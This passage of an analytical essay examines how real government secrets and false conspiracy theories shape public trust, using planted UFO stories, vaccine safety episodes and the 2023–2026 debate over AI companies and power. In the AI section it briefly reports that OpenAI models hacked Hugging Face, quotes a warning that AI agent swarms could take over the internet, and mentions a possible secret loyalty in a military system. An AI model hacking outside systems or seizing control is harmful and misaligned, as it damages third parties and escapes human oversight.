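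The deadline for claims is December 31, 2027. Stone (2025) objects that another expiry date leaves families wondering whether Congress will renew the law again. The law still leaves out some exposed communities, according to the Office of Rep. Moylan (2026), and a bill from James Moylan, Guam's delegate, would widen it further.

### Planted UFO stories

Secrecy about weapons also gave officials a reason to encourage false stories, a tactic suggested by the earlier arithmetic about careful and careless sources. The best evidence that some did so comes from The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America’s UFO Mythology* (2025), which draws on interviews with two dozen current and former officials, scientists and contractors, and on thousands of pages of documents and messages. Much of the article covers what the Pentagon's small All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office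 learned while investigating claims that the government hides alien technology.

The newspaper reported that in the 1980s an Air Force colonel gave doctored photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, a secret test site in Nevada. The Air Force was developing stealth fighters there and preferred that people who saw one think it was alien. Separately, for decades, new commanders of some secret programs were given a picture of a supposed alien craft and told that their program, "Yankee Blue", was trying to copy it. Many never learned that this was false. One official put the number of people involved at "hundreds and hundreds".

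In the third case, Robert Salas, an Air Force officer in a Montana bunker, lost control of ten nuclear missiles in 1967, just after guards reported a glowing object over the gate. His superiors ordered him never to discuss it. The Pentagon's investigators concluded that the Air Force had been using a glowing generator to simulate the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion and test whether it would disable the missiles, and had not told the men on duty.

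Officials have also used mundane cover stories to hide aircraft. IBTimes UK's *UFO Expert Mark Rodeghier Questions Air Force Secrecy* (2026) describes a CIA history that acknowledges misleading explanations for sightings of the U-2 spy plane. The evidence for these accounts varies a good deal.

| Story | Evidence | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Doctored photographs at the bar | A retired colonel's confession to investigators in 2023, as the newspaper reported it | Whether anyone ordered it from above |
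| "Yankee Blue" briefings | Former officers' testimony and officials' accounts; the Pentagon confirms that it found fake program materials | Whether it was a prank, a loyalty test or deliberate deception |
| Missile failure in Montana | The investigators' conclusion, with Pentagon documents from 1973 and 1978 that show such equipment | Whether the equipment was at that base in 1967 |
| False explanations for U-2 flights | The CIA's own published history | How many sightings the flights account for |

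The Montana explanation is the weakest, because both documents date from years after the event. Salas rejects it and still believes that aliens intervened to prevent a nuclear war. The investigators hadn't established whether the deceptions were a central policy or the work of local officers, so the claim that the Pentagon invented the UFO myth goes well beyond the evidence.

The All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024) found no evidence of hidden alien technology, but it did not mention any of the planted material. The newspaper reported that the Air Force had pushed to leave out details that might expose secret programs or damage careers. Sue Gough, a Pentagon spokeswoman, said instead that the inquiry into the fake materials wasn't finished. She promised the findings in a second volume, which the Pentagon expected to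 release later in 2025.

There is no sign that Volume 2 has come out. In July 2026 the Pentagon's online reading room, run by Washington Headquarters Services, listed Volume 1 but not Volume 2. AARO did publish a separate, late annual report on new sightings that month, described in The Black Vault's *AARO releases FY2025 UAP report months after statutory deadline*. The Pentagon has also been releasing old UFO files in batches in 2026. According to CBS News' *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault for "exotic material"* (2026), one file contains a contractor's plan for an underground vault to hold "exotic material or tissue". The contractor was still looking for the material, which a reader who saw only the headline could easily miss. Until Volume 2 appears, the public has a good newspaper story about the deception and only a brief official admission.

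### How critics came to be believed

The evidence critics needed depended on the kind of secret. Fallout left the test sites, so chemists in Japan and parents in St. Louis could collect it without anyone's permission. An injection in a hospital ward left nothing for outsiders to measure, and the patients' families relied on a persistent reporter and a cooperative cabinet secretary. The ranchers had the dead sheep but not the full record of what the government's veterinarians had thought. Salas was right that the Air Force had withheld information from him, but that gave him no evidence about what it was hiding.

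Exaggeration seems to have done limited harm to the fallout critics. The treaty came despite Pauling's totals, and his opponents in the Senate focused on his supposed communist connections. Sternglass made his claim six years after the treaty, too late to endanger it, though the claim may have made Tamplin easier to ignore. The planted UFO stories have probably done more lasting damage, including to the Pentagon. Members of Congress now refuse to believe its denials about aliens, which are very likely true.

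Outsiders can check some worries about AI for themselves, as they could measure fallout, because anyone can test a model that a company has released to the public. To discover a secret loyalty in a military system, they would need somebody to open the files, as they did with the plutonium injections.

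## Vaccine safety, where real harms sit among false claims

Governments collect much of the data needed to check alarms about vaccines, whereas critics of nuclear testing had to collect baby teeth to find out how much fallout children were absorbing. Governments know roughly how many people have had each vaccine and how often each illness normally occurs. Researchers can therefore check whether an illness is more common after vaccination, and they have confirmed some alarms and refuted others. Psychologists and economists have also measured how false alarms, and one real plot, affected people's willingness to vaccinate.

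### Two vaccines that did harm

On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, and the US government licensed it the same day. The vaccine was supposed to contain only poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. Within two weeks, doctors in the western states were reporting children who had become paralysed soon after the injection, with the paralysis often starting in the injected arm. Nearly all the early patients had received vaccine from one company, Cutter Laboratories in California. The surgeon general had Cutter withdraw its vaccine on April 27, and in May he suspended the whole program while government scientists inspected the other manufacturers. Some of Cutter's batches had contained live virus, which killed ten people and permanently paralysed about 160, including relatives and neighbors who caught polio from vaccinated children.

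In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, tested samples of Cutter's vaccine on monkeys, and some of them became paralysed. She told her superiors, but the government licensed the vaccine anyway. Eddy reported a laboratory result and accused nobody, so her case shows that officials can ignore a sound warning even when there are no wild ones to confuse it with. Vaccination resumed under stricter testing, and parents evidently kept using the vaccine, since American polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to under 6,000 in 1957.

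The clotting disorder caused by AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine was discovered in 2021, when false claims about COVID-19 vaccines were widespread. Doctors in several European countries noticed that a few recently vaccinated people had blood clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, and a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. In mid-March, Germany's vaccine regulator reported seven cases of clots in these veins among about 1.6 million vaccinated people, when it would have expected about one. If one is the right average, chance alone would produce seven or more cases about once in 12,000 times.

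That calculation slightly overstates the evidence, because regulators watch for many illnesses at once and doctors report more cases after hearing about a problem. But German and Norwegian doctors soon found the mechanism, an antibody that made the patients' platelets clump. By the end of March, British regulators had counted 79 cases, 19 of them fatal, after about 20 million doses. On April 7 European regulators listed the disorder as a very rare side effect, and Britain decided to offer healthy adults under 30 a different vaccine.

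Regulators noticed this problem and acted on it within weeks, despite the rumors about microchips and infertility. They could compare the number of cases with the number they expected, so they didn't have to decide whether the people raising the alarm were cranks. Nobody can make that comparison for AI-enabled coups, because they have no normal rate.

### The false claim about MMR and autism

The belief that the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism started with a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues. The paper described 12 children with bowel disease and developmental problems, and reported that parents or doctors had linked the problems to the vaccine in eight of them. The study had no comparison group. Around nine in ten British children received MMR at the time, usually soon after their first birthday, and parents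 often first notice signs of autism in the following months. Many parents would therefore have seen autism appear after the vaccine even if the two were unrelated.

The journalist Brian Deer later found that lawyers preparing a case against vaccine manufacturers had been paying Wakefield, and that the paper misreported the children's histories. *The Lancet* retracted it in 2010, and Wakefield lost his medical license. In 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues reported on a study that followed 657,461 Danish children and found that vaccinated children were no more likely to develop autism than unvaccinated ones.

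At first, Wakefield's claim looked like a documented concern rather than conspiratorial alarm, because it came from a doctor at a London teaching hospital and appeared in a leading journal. Other researchers could check it, and when they did, they found it was wrong. A conspiracy theory then helped believers explain away the evidence. *The Effects of Anti-Vaccine Conspiracy Theories on Vaccination Intentions* (Jolley and Douglas, 2014) describes the most popular version, in which drug companies make so much money from vaccines that they bribe researchers to fake data and hide side effects. As in the pattern Keeley described, believers have to distrust everyone who could have checked the claim.

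In England, the share of two-year-olds who had received MMR fell from about 92 percent in the mid-1990s to 80 percent in 2003–04. By 2008 British health officials considered measles endemic again, 14 years after they had stopped it from spreading. Wakefield's paper and years of news coverage that treated a link between MMR and autism as an open question both contributed, and nobody can say how much damage the conspiracy theories did separately.

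### What reading a conspiracy theory does

Jolley and Douglas measured that effect in an experiment with Americans recruited online in 2013. One group read an article saying that the vaccine industry misrepresents its data for profit and that vaccines may do more harm than good. Another read an article rejecting those claims, and a control group read nothing. All participants then imagined being the parent of Sophie, an eight-month-old whose doctor was offering a vaccine against "dysomeria", an invented disease. The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

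| What participants read | Belief in anti-vaccine conspiracy theories | Intention to vaccinate Sophie |
|---|---|---|
| Article supporting the theories (60 people) | 4.11 | 4.87 |
| Nothing (66 people) | 3.56 | 5.47 |
| Article rejecting the theories (62 people) | 2.93 | 5.69 |

Reading the conspiracy article lowered people's intention to vaccinate by about 0.37 standard deviations compared with reading nothing, a small to medium effect. Which article people read, if any, accounted for 5 percent of the variation in their answers. Even a small drop can matter for measles, because stopping its spread takes vaccination rates of about 95 percent. The article against the conspiracy theories reduced belief in them, but its readers weren't significantly more willing to vaccinate than people who had read nothing.

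There are reasons to be careful with these figures. Jolley and Douglas dropped 58 of the original 246 participants for rushing or not paying attention, including 26 from the group that read the conspiracy article but only 13 from the control group, which had no article to rush through. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than what they read. Participants also answered right after reading, and the questions were about an imaginary child.

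Another problem is that the article said both that vaccines are dangerous and that somebody is hiding the danger. Of the four explanations Jolley and Douglas tested, only an increased sense of danger helped account for the fall relative to both of the other groups. An article that called vaccines dangerous without alleging a plot might have done just as much damage.

Their survey of 89 British parents had found that those who believed more anti-vaccine conspiracy theories were less willing to vaccinate Sophie, with a correlation of −0.40. This correlation could also arise if people decide against a vaccine first and then use conspiracy theories to justify the decision. PsyPost's *Rationalizing vaccine hesitancy* describes a later experiment that tested this by asking frightened participants to think of reasons either for or against vaccinating. Thinking of reasons against it made them less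 willing to vaccinate, and less willing participants believed conspiracy theories more. But the exercise didn't change conspiracy beliefs directly, so the evidence for this explanation is fairly weak.

Conspiracy stories can evidently persuade people who weren't already committed to them. Average belief among readers of the conspiracy article was only just above the middle of the scale. For AI, this suggests that an unfounded story about a plot could make people more suspicious of the companies it accuses. The study doesn't show how the story would affect people's views of a careful critic of those companies, because Jolley and Douglas didn't ask participants about anyone who raised better-founded worries about vaccines.

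### Conspiracy beliefs that go with more caution

Belief in conspiracy theories doesn't always go with vaccine refusal. Wang and Kim (2021), in *The Paradox of Conspiracy Theory*, surveyed 1,525 South Koreans in August 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was widely available. People who agreed more with seven conspiratorial statements were also slightly more willing to be vaccinated (a correlation of 0.18).

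People with strong conspiracy beliefs were no more likely to wash their hands, wear masks or take other precautions. A small positive link appeared only when the researchers controlled for factors such as trust in the government and confidence in one's ability to take precautions. Believers tended to have less of both. The link therefore comes from comparing believers and non-believers who trust the government equally, and there may not be many such believers.

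Many of the seven statements were also quite mild. One said that politicians don't honestly reveal their intentions about COVID-19, and another said that the government is hiding something from the public. A person can agree with both and still want a vaccine. Only two said that somebody had created the virus on purpose. People whose health had worsened since the pandemic began scored higher on both conspiracy belief and willingness to be vaccinated. This could explain part of the link between the two, although the link remained after the researchers allowed for worsening health.

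Wang and Kim suggest several explanations, including Korea's collectivist culture and the wording of their questions, and they warn against generalising. The most useful explanation may be that different conspiracy theories have different effects. They cite earlier research in which people who thought COVID-19 was a hoax resisted precautions, while people who thought it was a biological weapon tended to make preparations to protect themselves. Most conspiracy theories about AI and power say that the danger is real and deliberate, so they might make people more cautious, though not necessarily about the right things.

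### A real plot in Pakistan

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. To get DNA from the children there, it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign. Afridi hired health workers who didn't know the campaign's real purpose. They started in a poor part of the city in March and moved to the suburb around the compound a few weeks later. It is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and on July 11 *The Guardian* revealed the scheme.

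The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that polio vaccination was a Western plot to sterilise Muslims. Now they could point to a real Western plot that had used vaccinators. A June 2012 religious edict warned that "polio agents could also be spies" and cited Afridi.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated how much vaccination fell. The working paper they published a year earlier, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), explains the method in detail. They used household survey records for 18,795 young children in 115 districts and made two comparisons at once. One was between children born after July 2011 and children born early enough that their parents had probably decided about vaccination before the news broke. The other was between districts where Islamist parties had done well in the 2008 election and districts where they had done badly, because parents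 in the first kind were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban. If vaccination fell more between the older and younger children where Islamist support was stronger, the researchers attributed the extra fall to the scandal and the propaganda that followed. In simplified form, they estimated

vaccinated = β × (born after the news × Islamist support in the district) + district + month of birth + age

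where the last three terms allow for lasting differences between districts, changes that affected the whole country, and the child's age at the interview. The number of interest is β. It was −0.058 for a first dose of polio vaccine, so vaccination fell by an extra 5.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of Islamist support. For measles and for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, the extra fall was 5.4 points.

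Districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support had a fall of 23 to 39 percent compared with districts at the 10th percentile. These figures don't measure the fall for Pakistan as a whole, because the method removes any change that all districts shared.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann checked other explanations. Vaccination had not been falling faster in the more Islamist districts before the news. The number of vaccination drives didn't change differently there after it, so the cause was probably parents refusing vaccines rather than a shortage of vaccinators. Attacks on health workers began only in July 2012, when the last children in the study were being born. The fall in vaccination was about three points larger for girls, which fits the rumor that the vaccine would sterilise them. Parents in these districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a formally trained doctor.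 Polio became more common, with about 0.8 extra cases per district for each standard deviation of Islamist support, though this figure is rougher because the researchers lacked data for 2012 and 2013.

Vaccination rates fell most where many people didn't get their news from mainstream media, even though those media had covered the CIA's scheme thoroughly. So parents were probably reacting to how the Taliban used the scheme, rather than to the scheme itself. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers measured people's news habits in 2013, after the scandal.

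As far as anyone knows, the vaccine Afridi's team gave children was genuine and safe. The scandal was good evidence that a vaccinator might be a spy, but almost no evidence that vaccines cause sterility. Still, parents who had learned that the first accusation was true had less reason to trust the people who denied the second, so a real conspiracy made a false conspiracy theory more believable. Anyone who wants fewer conspiracy theories about AI therefore has a reason to want AI companies and governments to avoid secret schemes, even well-intentioned ones.

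The shortfall was smaller among children born after mid-2012, perhaps because vaccinators had begun working with religious leaders and carrying religious rulings in favor of vaccines. The deans of twelve American schools of public health protested to President Obama in January 2013, and the White House later said that the CIA had promised not to use vaccination programs as cover again. Trust doesn't always recover so quickly. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite research by Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker, who found that Black men living near Tuskegee saw doctors less after the syphilis study became public.

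### Admitting a vaccine's drawbacks

Health officials who know about a vaccine's drawbacks have to decide how openly to discuss them. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested this choice in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, using preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read a vague description of a vaccine, and others read a specific one that disclosed either good or bad features.

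Disclosing a vaccine's bad features made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* goes a little further and says that vague reassurance reduced acceptance. Michael Bang Petersen, who led the study, explains that people who get vague information feel that somebody may be misleading them. People who hesitate because of a known side effect can at least discuss it with a doctor.

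In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), 328 British adults read a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, written either with certainty or with openness about what scientists didn't know. They then read information that contradicted it. Those who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government, and their intention to be vaccinated fell further, by 0.34 standard deviations. Bolton and Katok had likewise found that wrong forecasts damaged the credibility of firm advice more than that of a stated probability.

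Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks may not make people much less willing to take it. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* reports two British experiments from 2021 in which telling people about a vaccine's risks and benefits barely changed their intentions. The results may differ from Petersen and colleagues' because of how bad the disclosed drawback was.

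Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were reluctant to have a COVID-19 vaccine. Almost 35 percent said what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61 percent of that group felt key information was missing. But people who have already decided against a vaccine may blame officials for doubts they would have had anyway.

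In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website, which had said that vaccines don't cause autism, to say that scientists couldn't rule it out. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans were shown the old wording, shown the new wording, or put in a control group. People who read the new wording thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to be vaccinated. They also trusted the agency less and were more open to conspiracy theories. So an authority that can gain trust by admitting a real drawback can also lose it by suggesting a doubt that the evidence doesn't support. The same distinction applies to AI companies that publish their models' failures, and to critics who say how sure they are.

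### Whether researchers hold back safety findings

False alarms could suppress legitimate warnings by making honest people afraid to speak. The American science journalist Melinda Wenner Moyer argued in the *New York Times* in 2018 that this was happening in vaccine research. She wrote that scientists often didn't want to talk to her when she tried to report on unexpected findings. She concluded from those who did talk that researchers were playing down unwelcome results because they feared encouraging people to refuse vaccines, and were perhaps avoiding some studies altogether.

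Avindra Nath, a neurologist at the US National Institutes of Health who had examined patients with lasting symptoms after COVID-19 vaccination, told *Science* in 2022 that researchers had to be very careful before blaming the vaccines, because a wrong conclusion would have huge implications. His warning may reflect the same worry about activists, but a careful scientist would say the same thing without that worry. Outsiders can't easily tell whether researchers are being cautious because the evidence is weak or are reluctant to publish strong evidence.

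Researchers have published some findings that activists could use. In 1999 the US government stopped recommending a vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, less than a year after licensing it, because about one baby in 10,000 developed a blocked bowel. In 2010 Finnish and Swedish researchers linked a swine flu vaccine to narcolepsy. The same year, the Canadian epidemiologist Danuta Skowronski and her colleagues published evidence that people who had received the previous winter's flu vaccine were more likely to fall ill with the new pandemic strain. The finding was very unwelcome during a vaccination campaign, and other scientists were suspicious of it, but a respected journal published it.

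These examples make it unlikely that researchers routinely hide serious harms. They can't rule out that some leave smaller or more ambiguous findings unpublished, because unsubmitted papers go unseen. The testimony is good evidence that some researchers feel pressure, but not of how often they give in to it. Researchers could test the claim by checking whether, among all preregistered vaccine safety studies, those with unwelcome results were less likely to be published.

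If researchers do hold back findings, they are probably making a mistake even by their own standards. They would protect vaccination rates now but risk a larger loss of trust later, if someone else publishes the findings and activists can truthfully say that scientists hid them. An AI researcher who keeps quiet about a company's misconduct for fear of sounding like a conspiracy theorist would run the same risk.

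### American vaccine advice since 2025

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had spent years promoting the claim that vaccines cause autism, became US health secretary in February 2025. That June he dismissed all 17 members of the panel that advises the CDC on who should receive which vaccines, saying he wanted to restore public confidence, and appointed new members. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for every child from 17 to 11. The American Public Health Association and its partners have sued over the new schedule and the new panel.

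Some of the new panel's concerns had a real basis. *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know* (Lee, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the panel advised against giving children under four a single injection that combines the MMR and chickenpox vaccines. Researchers had known for more than 15 years that the combined injection causes slightly more fever-related seizures than separate ones do, roughly one extra case for every 2,500 children, and the CDC already preferred separate injections for the first dose. A parent who had heard only that Kennedy's panel was unscientific might have dismissed this risk along with the claim about autism.

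On August 10, 2026, President Trump signed an order calling for doctors to spread childhood vaccines over separate visits, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). Kennedy was also seeking new members for a different committee, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which had not met since 2024. Later that month, he gave the public 30 days to comment on whether the government should change how it classifies vaccines (Dunleavy, 2026, *After Trump order, RFK Jr. seeks input on US pediatric vaccine recommendations*).

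By late September the CDC had largely stopped making new vaccine recommendations. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) gives the example of a new flu vaccine that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just approved after it did well in tests on older adults. The FDA approves vaccines, but the CDC separately advises who should get them.

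Safety research also came under new political pressure. In July 2025 Danish researchers reported on 1.2 million children and found no link between the aluminum in some vaccines and 50 chronic conditions. Kennedy publicly demanded that the journal retract the study, and the editors refused. In November Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's chief vaccine regulator, told his staff in a memo that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children. He didn't include the evidence other doctors would have needed to check the cases. The vaccines can cause heart inflammation and may have caused some of those deaths. But without the case details, people mostly had to judge the claim by their opinion of the officials making it.

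For years, people worried that wild claims about vaccines would lead the public to ignore real injuries. Under Kennedy, wild claims gained official backing, which shows that conspiratorial alarm can win power as well as discredit the people who raise it. That hasn't helped careful critics. CDC scientists who find a real side effect now have to announce it through the agency that changed its page on autism. As in the earlier worked example, a careful source and a careless one share a name, and a doctor reading the announcement may have no quick way to tell which one wrote it.

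## The debate over AI and power since 2023

The only evidence about the effects of the AI debate is a public record of who accused whom, what they could prove and what happened next. That record is much better at showing which claims had evidence behind them than what any of them caused. Voters, reporters and legislators all heard the same warnings and accusations at about the same time, so researchers can't compare people who heard them with people who didn't.

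The debate grew rapidly in 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics asked why anyone would keep building such a technology, and some concluded that the executives could not be sincere. The debate became much more intense in 2026. OpenAI models hacked the company Hugging Face in July, and on September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months because he thought AI might destroy humanity. His announcement had drawn 173 million views by the time Johnston (2026) wrote about it later that month in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

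Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one behind the hack "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Unlike most warnings about AI, this one has a date, so people can check it by September 2027, although they may still disagree about the result because of the phrase "could be capable".

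### The story of a corporate plot

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, sorts the accusations against AI companies into three stories. In the first, executives call their product dangerous to make it sound powerful. In the second, they talk about extinction so that newspapers cover less of the harm AI does now. The third and most popular story is regulatory capture, in which they want rules that only a few big, well-connected companies can satisfy.

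Versions of all three stories are easy to find. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) calls the press's obsession with doomsday a misdirection that hides the collapse of American regulators. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accuses AI companies of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Don't Fear AI—Fear the CEOs Behind the Curtain* (2026) combines the second and third stories.

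Other critics make a similar complaint without alleging a plot. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI more consolidated. That could be true even if everyone involved is honest. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, focuses on the companies that profit from the story, Anthropic and OpenAI.

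O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, goes further and calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He says the way it distracts from present harms is "neither accidental nor benign". Some of his evidence is solid. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. Microsoft had no formal control over the board but still had a large say in who ran the company.

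But this shows who holds power at OpenAI, not why anyone warns about extinction. O'Sullivan infers the motive by asking who gains. His own history of the idea makes that inference harder to support, because he traces it to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s and to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, all before OpenAI and Anthropic existed.

Alexander's first argument against the plot theory is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. He also cites people who gave up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not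 to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander's comparison is somewhat weaker than he suggests. He gives no matching figure for company employees, so the survey can't show that the two groups are equally worried. He also says that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, wasn't affiliated with a major AI company, just after explaining that Hinton had quit a job at Google. Even so, anyone who thinks the warnings are a plot still has to explain why people with no commercial interest give the same warning. If people would give it without a commercial motive, an executive giving it is hardly evidence of a plot.

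His second argument is that Amodei and Altman could hardly have invented the danger to promote their companies, because they warned of it before starting them. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei debated the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity, and a 62-page record of the conversation survives. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

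Finally, Alexander says that the plots would be "incredibly dumb". President Trump made much the same point while attacking the companies, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to insult their business sense, but his question is also a reason to doubt that they were scheming to get rich. And if fear sold AI, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, would have reason to spread it, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the risks overblown.

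### Sincere people with something to gain

Alexander concludes that all three stories are clearly false. He is right to reject the claim that executives are warning of a danger they don't believe in. But he hasn't ruled out regulatory capture, because people can honestly fear a technology and still want rules that suit their own company.

The political scientist David Karpf (2026) had made this argument five weeks earlier in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. He accepts that the warnings aren't "just marketing hype" and that the people giving them believe what they say. He still expects Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk to say whatever serves their immediate interests and to abandon any promise that becomes inconvenient. Karpf overreaches when he describes Rationalism, the online movement to which many AI safety researchers belong, as essentially a cult, and when he says that its members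 don't want the government to regulate AI. Within days, Amodei and Altman were publicly asking for more government oversight.

A leaked document soon gave his main point some support. On October 16, the day after Alexander's post, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. He inferred that business interests had won out over safety, but a company might also propose a weak bill because it thinks a strong one can't pass. Anyone can check his comparison of the bills by reading them, but not his inference about motives.

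Altman's record is also mixed. After his stark warning in 2015, he said in late 2023 that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay about the coming age of AI didn't mention the possibility. That same year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. By September 2026 he was calling for slower development again. His statements alone can't show whether he changed his mind each time as the technology changed or emphasised whatever suited the company.

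Sincere belief can even help concentrate power, as Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He is replying to a different post by Alexander, which defended a plan for the more responsible companies to build very powerful AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin compares this with a tech entrepreneur's openly jingoistic plan and finds the same reasoning in both: AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", so we should get there first. That reasoning can leave a few people with enormous power even if nobody plots to get it.

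The exchange resembles the one over the National Security Agency's "dossiers". A 2013 transcript refutes any critic who says that Anthropic invented the danger of extinction. A reader who sees the refutation may also stop worrying about Anthropic's influence over legislation, which the transcript has nothing to do with. Alexander's post encourages that mistake by treating the capture story as another version of the plot. Nobody has measured how many readers make the mistake.

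### Artificial general intelligence as a conspiracy theory

In October 2025, MIT Technology Review published Will Douglas Heaven's essay *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*. Heaven argued that belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can, resembles belief in a conspiracy theory, partly because believers can set a new date whenever a prediction fails. O'Sullivan similarly complains that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century.

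The belief Heaven criticizes isn't a conspiracy theory by the usual scholarly definition, because it doesn't involve anyone secretly coordinating anything. He is accusing believers of exaggeration, and that accusation has become much less convincing. Vitalik Buterin points out that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024, and that in 2026 AI is proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Such results don't settle whether AI will replace everything people do, but they show that the field isn't just postponing its promises.

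### A scheme for global control

Critics on the right suspect governments and international bodies more often than companies. Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, asks whether warnings about AI are an excuse for global control. Phrasing the accusation as a question lets a writer suggest a plot without having to show that one exists.

In posts on September 14 that used the words "HOAX" and "SICK conspiracy," President Trump claimed there was a plot against AI and data centers. He said it pleased only China and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He offered no evidence of a conspiracy. Eight days later, he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI.

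Some people do openly call for international control of AI. Altman had just asked for the government's help with "international coordination". In 2017 an adviser whom Amodei had hired at OpenAI proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would work with an international body similar to NATO. A reader can reasonably oppose such a body because it would hold too much power. But the accusers also claim, without support, that its advocates don't really fear AI and have a hidden purpose.

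The government remained interested in AI safety after Trump's posts. He met AI executives at the White House on September 29. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December his administration was in effect requiring companies to get approval before releasing advanced models. The White House had also told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Trump's rhetoric was a poor guide to policy, since officials were imposing safety requirements while he called the danger a hoax.

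Safety advocates have answered with a similar accusation. Johnston, who openly sides with them, collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling AI safety a "doomer cult" or linking it to the "woke left". All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts belonged to industry-funded political groups, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or the White House. Johnston concludes that those who accuse safety advocates of running a paid influence campaign could equally be accused of running one themselves.

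Johnston has good evidence about who was posting and whom some of them work for, but weaker evidence that they coordinated. People who dislike AI safety would all have had something to say after a resignation that drew 173 million views, even if they had never spoken to each other. He also looked for accounts that were already promoting the story, so his sample can't show what share of the criticism came from industry. He acknowledges that some of the busiest critics have no known ties to industry and that the safety groups are well funded too.

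### Keeping citizens dependent

Benjamin Dow's article in The Skeptic doesn't name anyone who believes that AI is a plot to make people depend on a basic income, so it is hard to tell how common the belief is. Executives have speculated openly about a related idea. In a 2024 essay, for example, Amodei imagined one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people. Critics can object to that idea without believing that anyone is building AI to bring it about.

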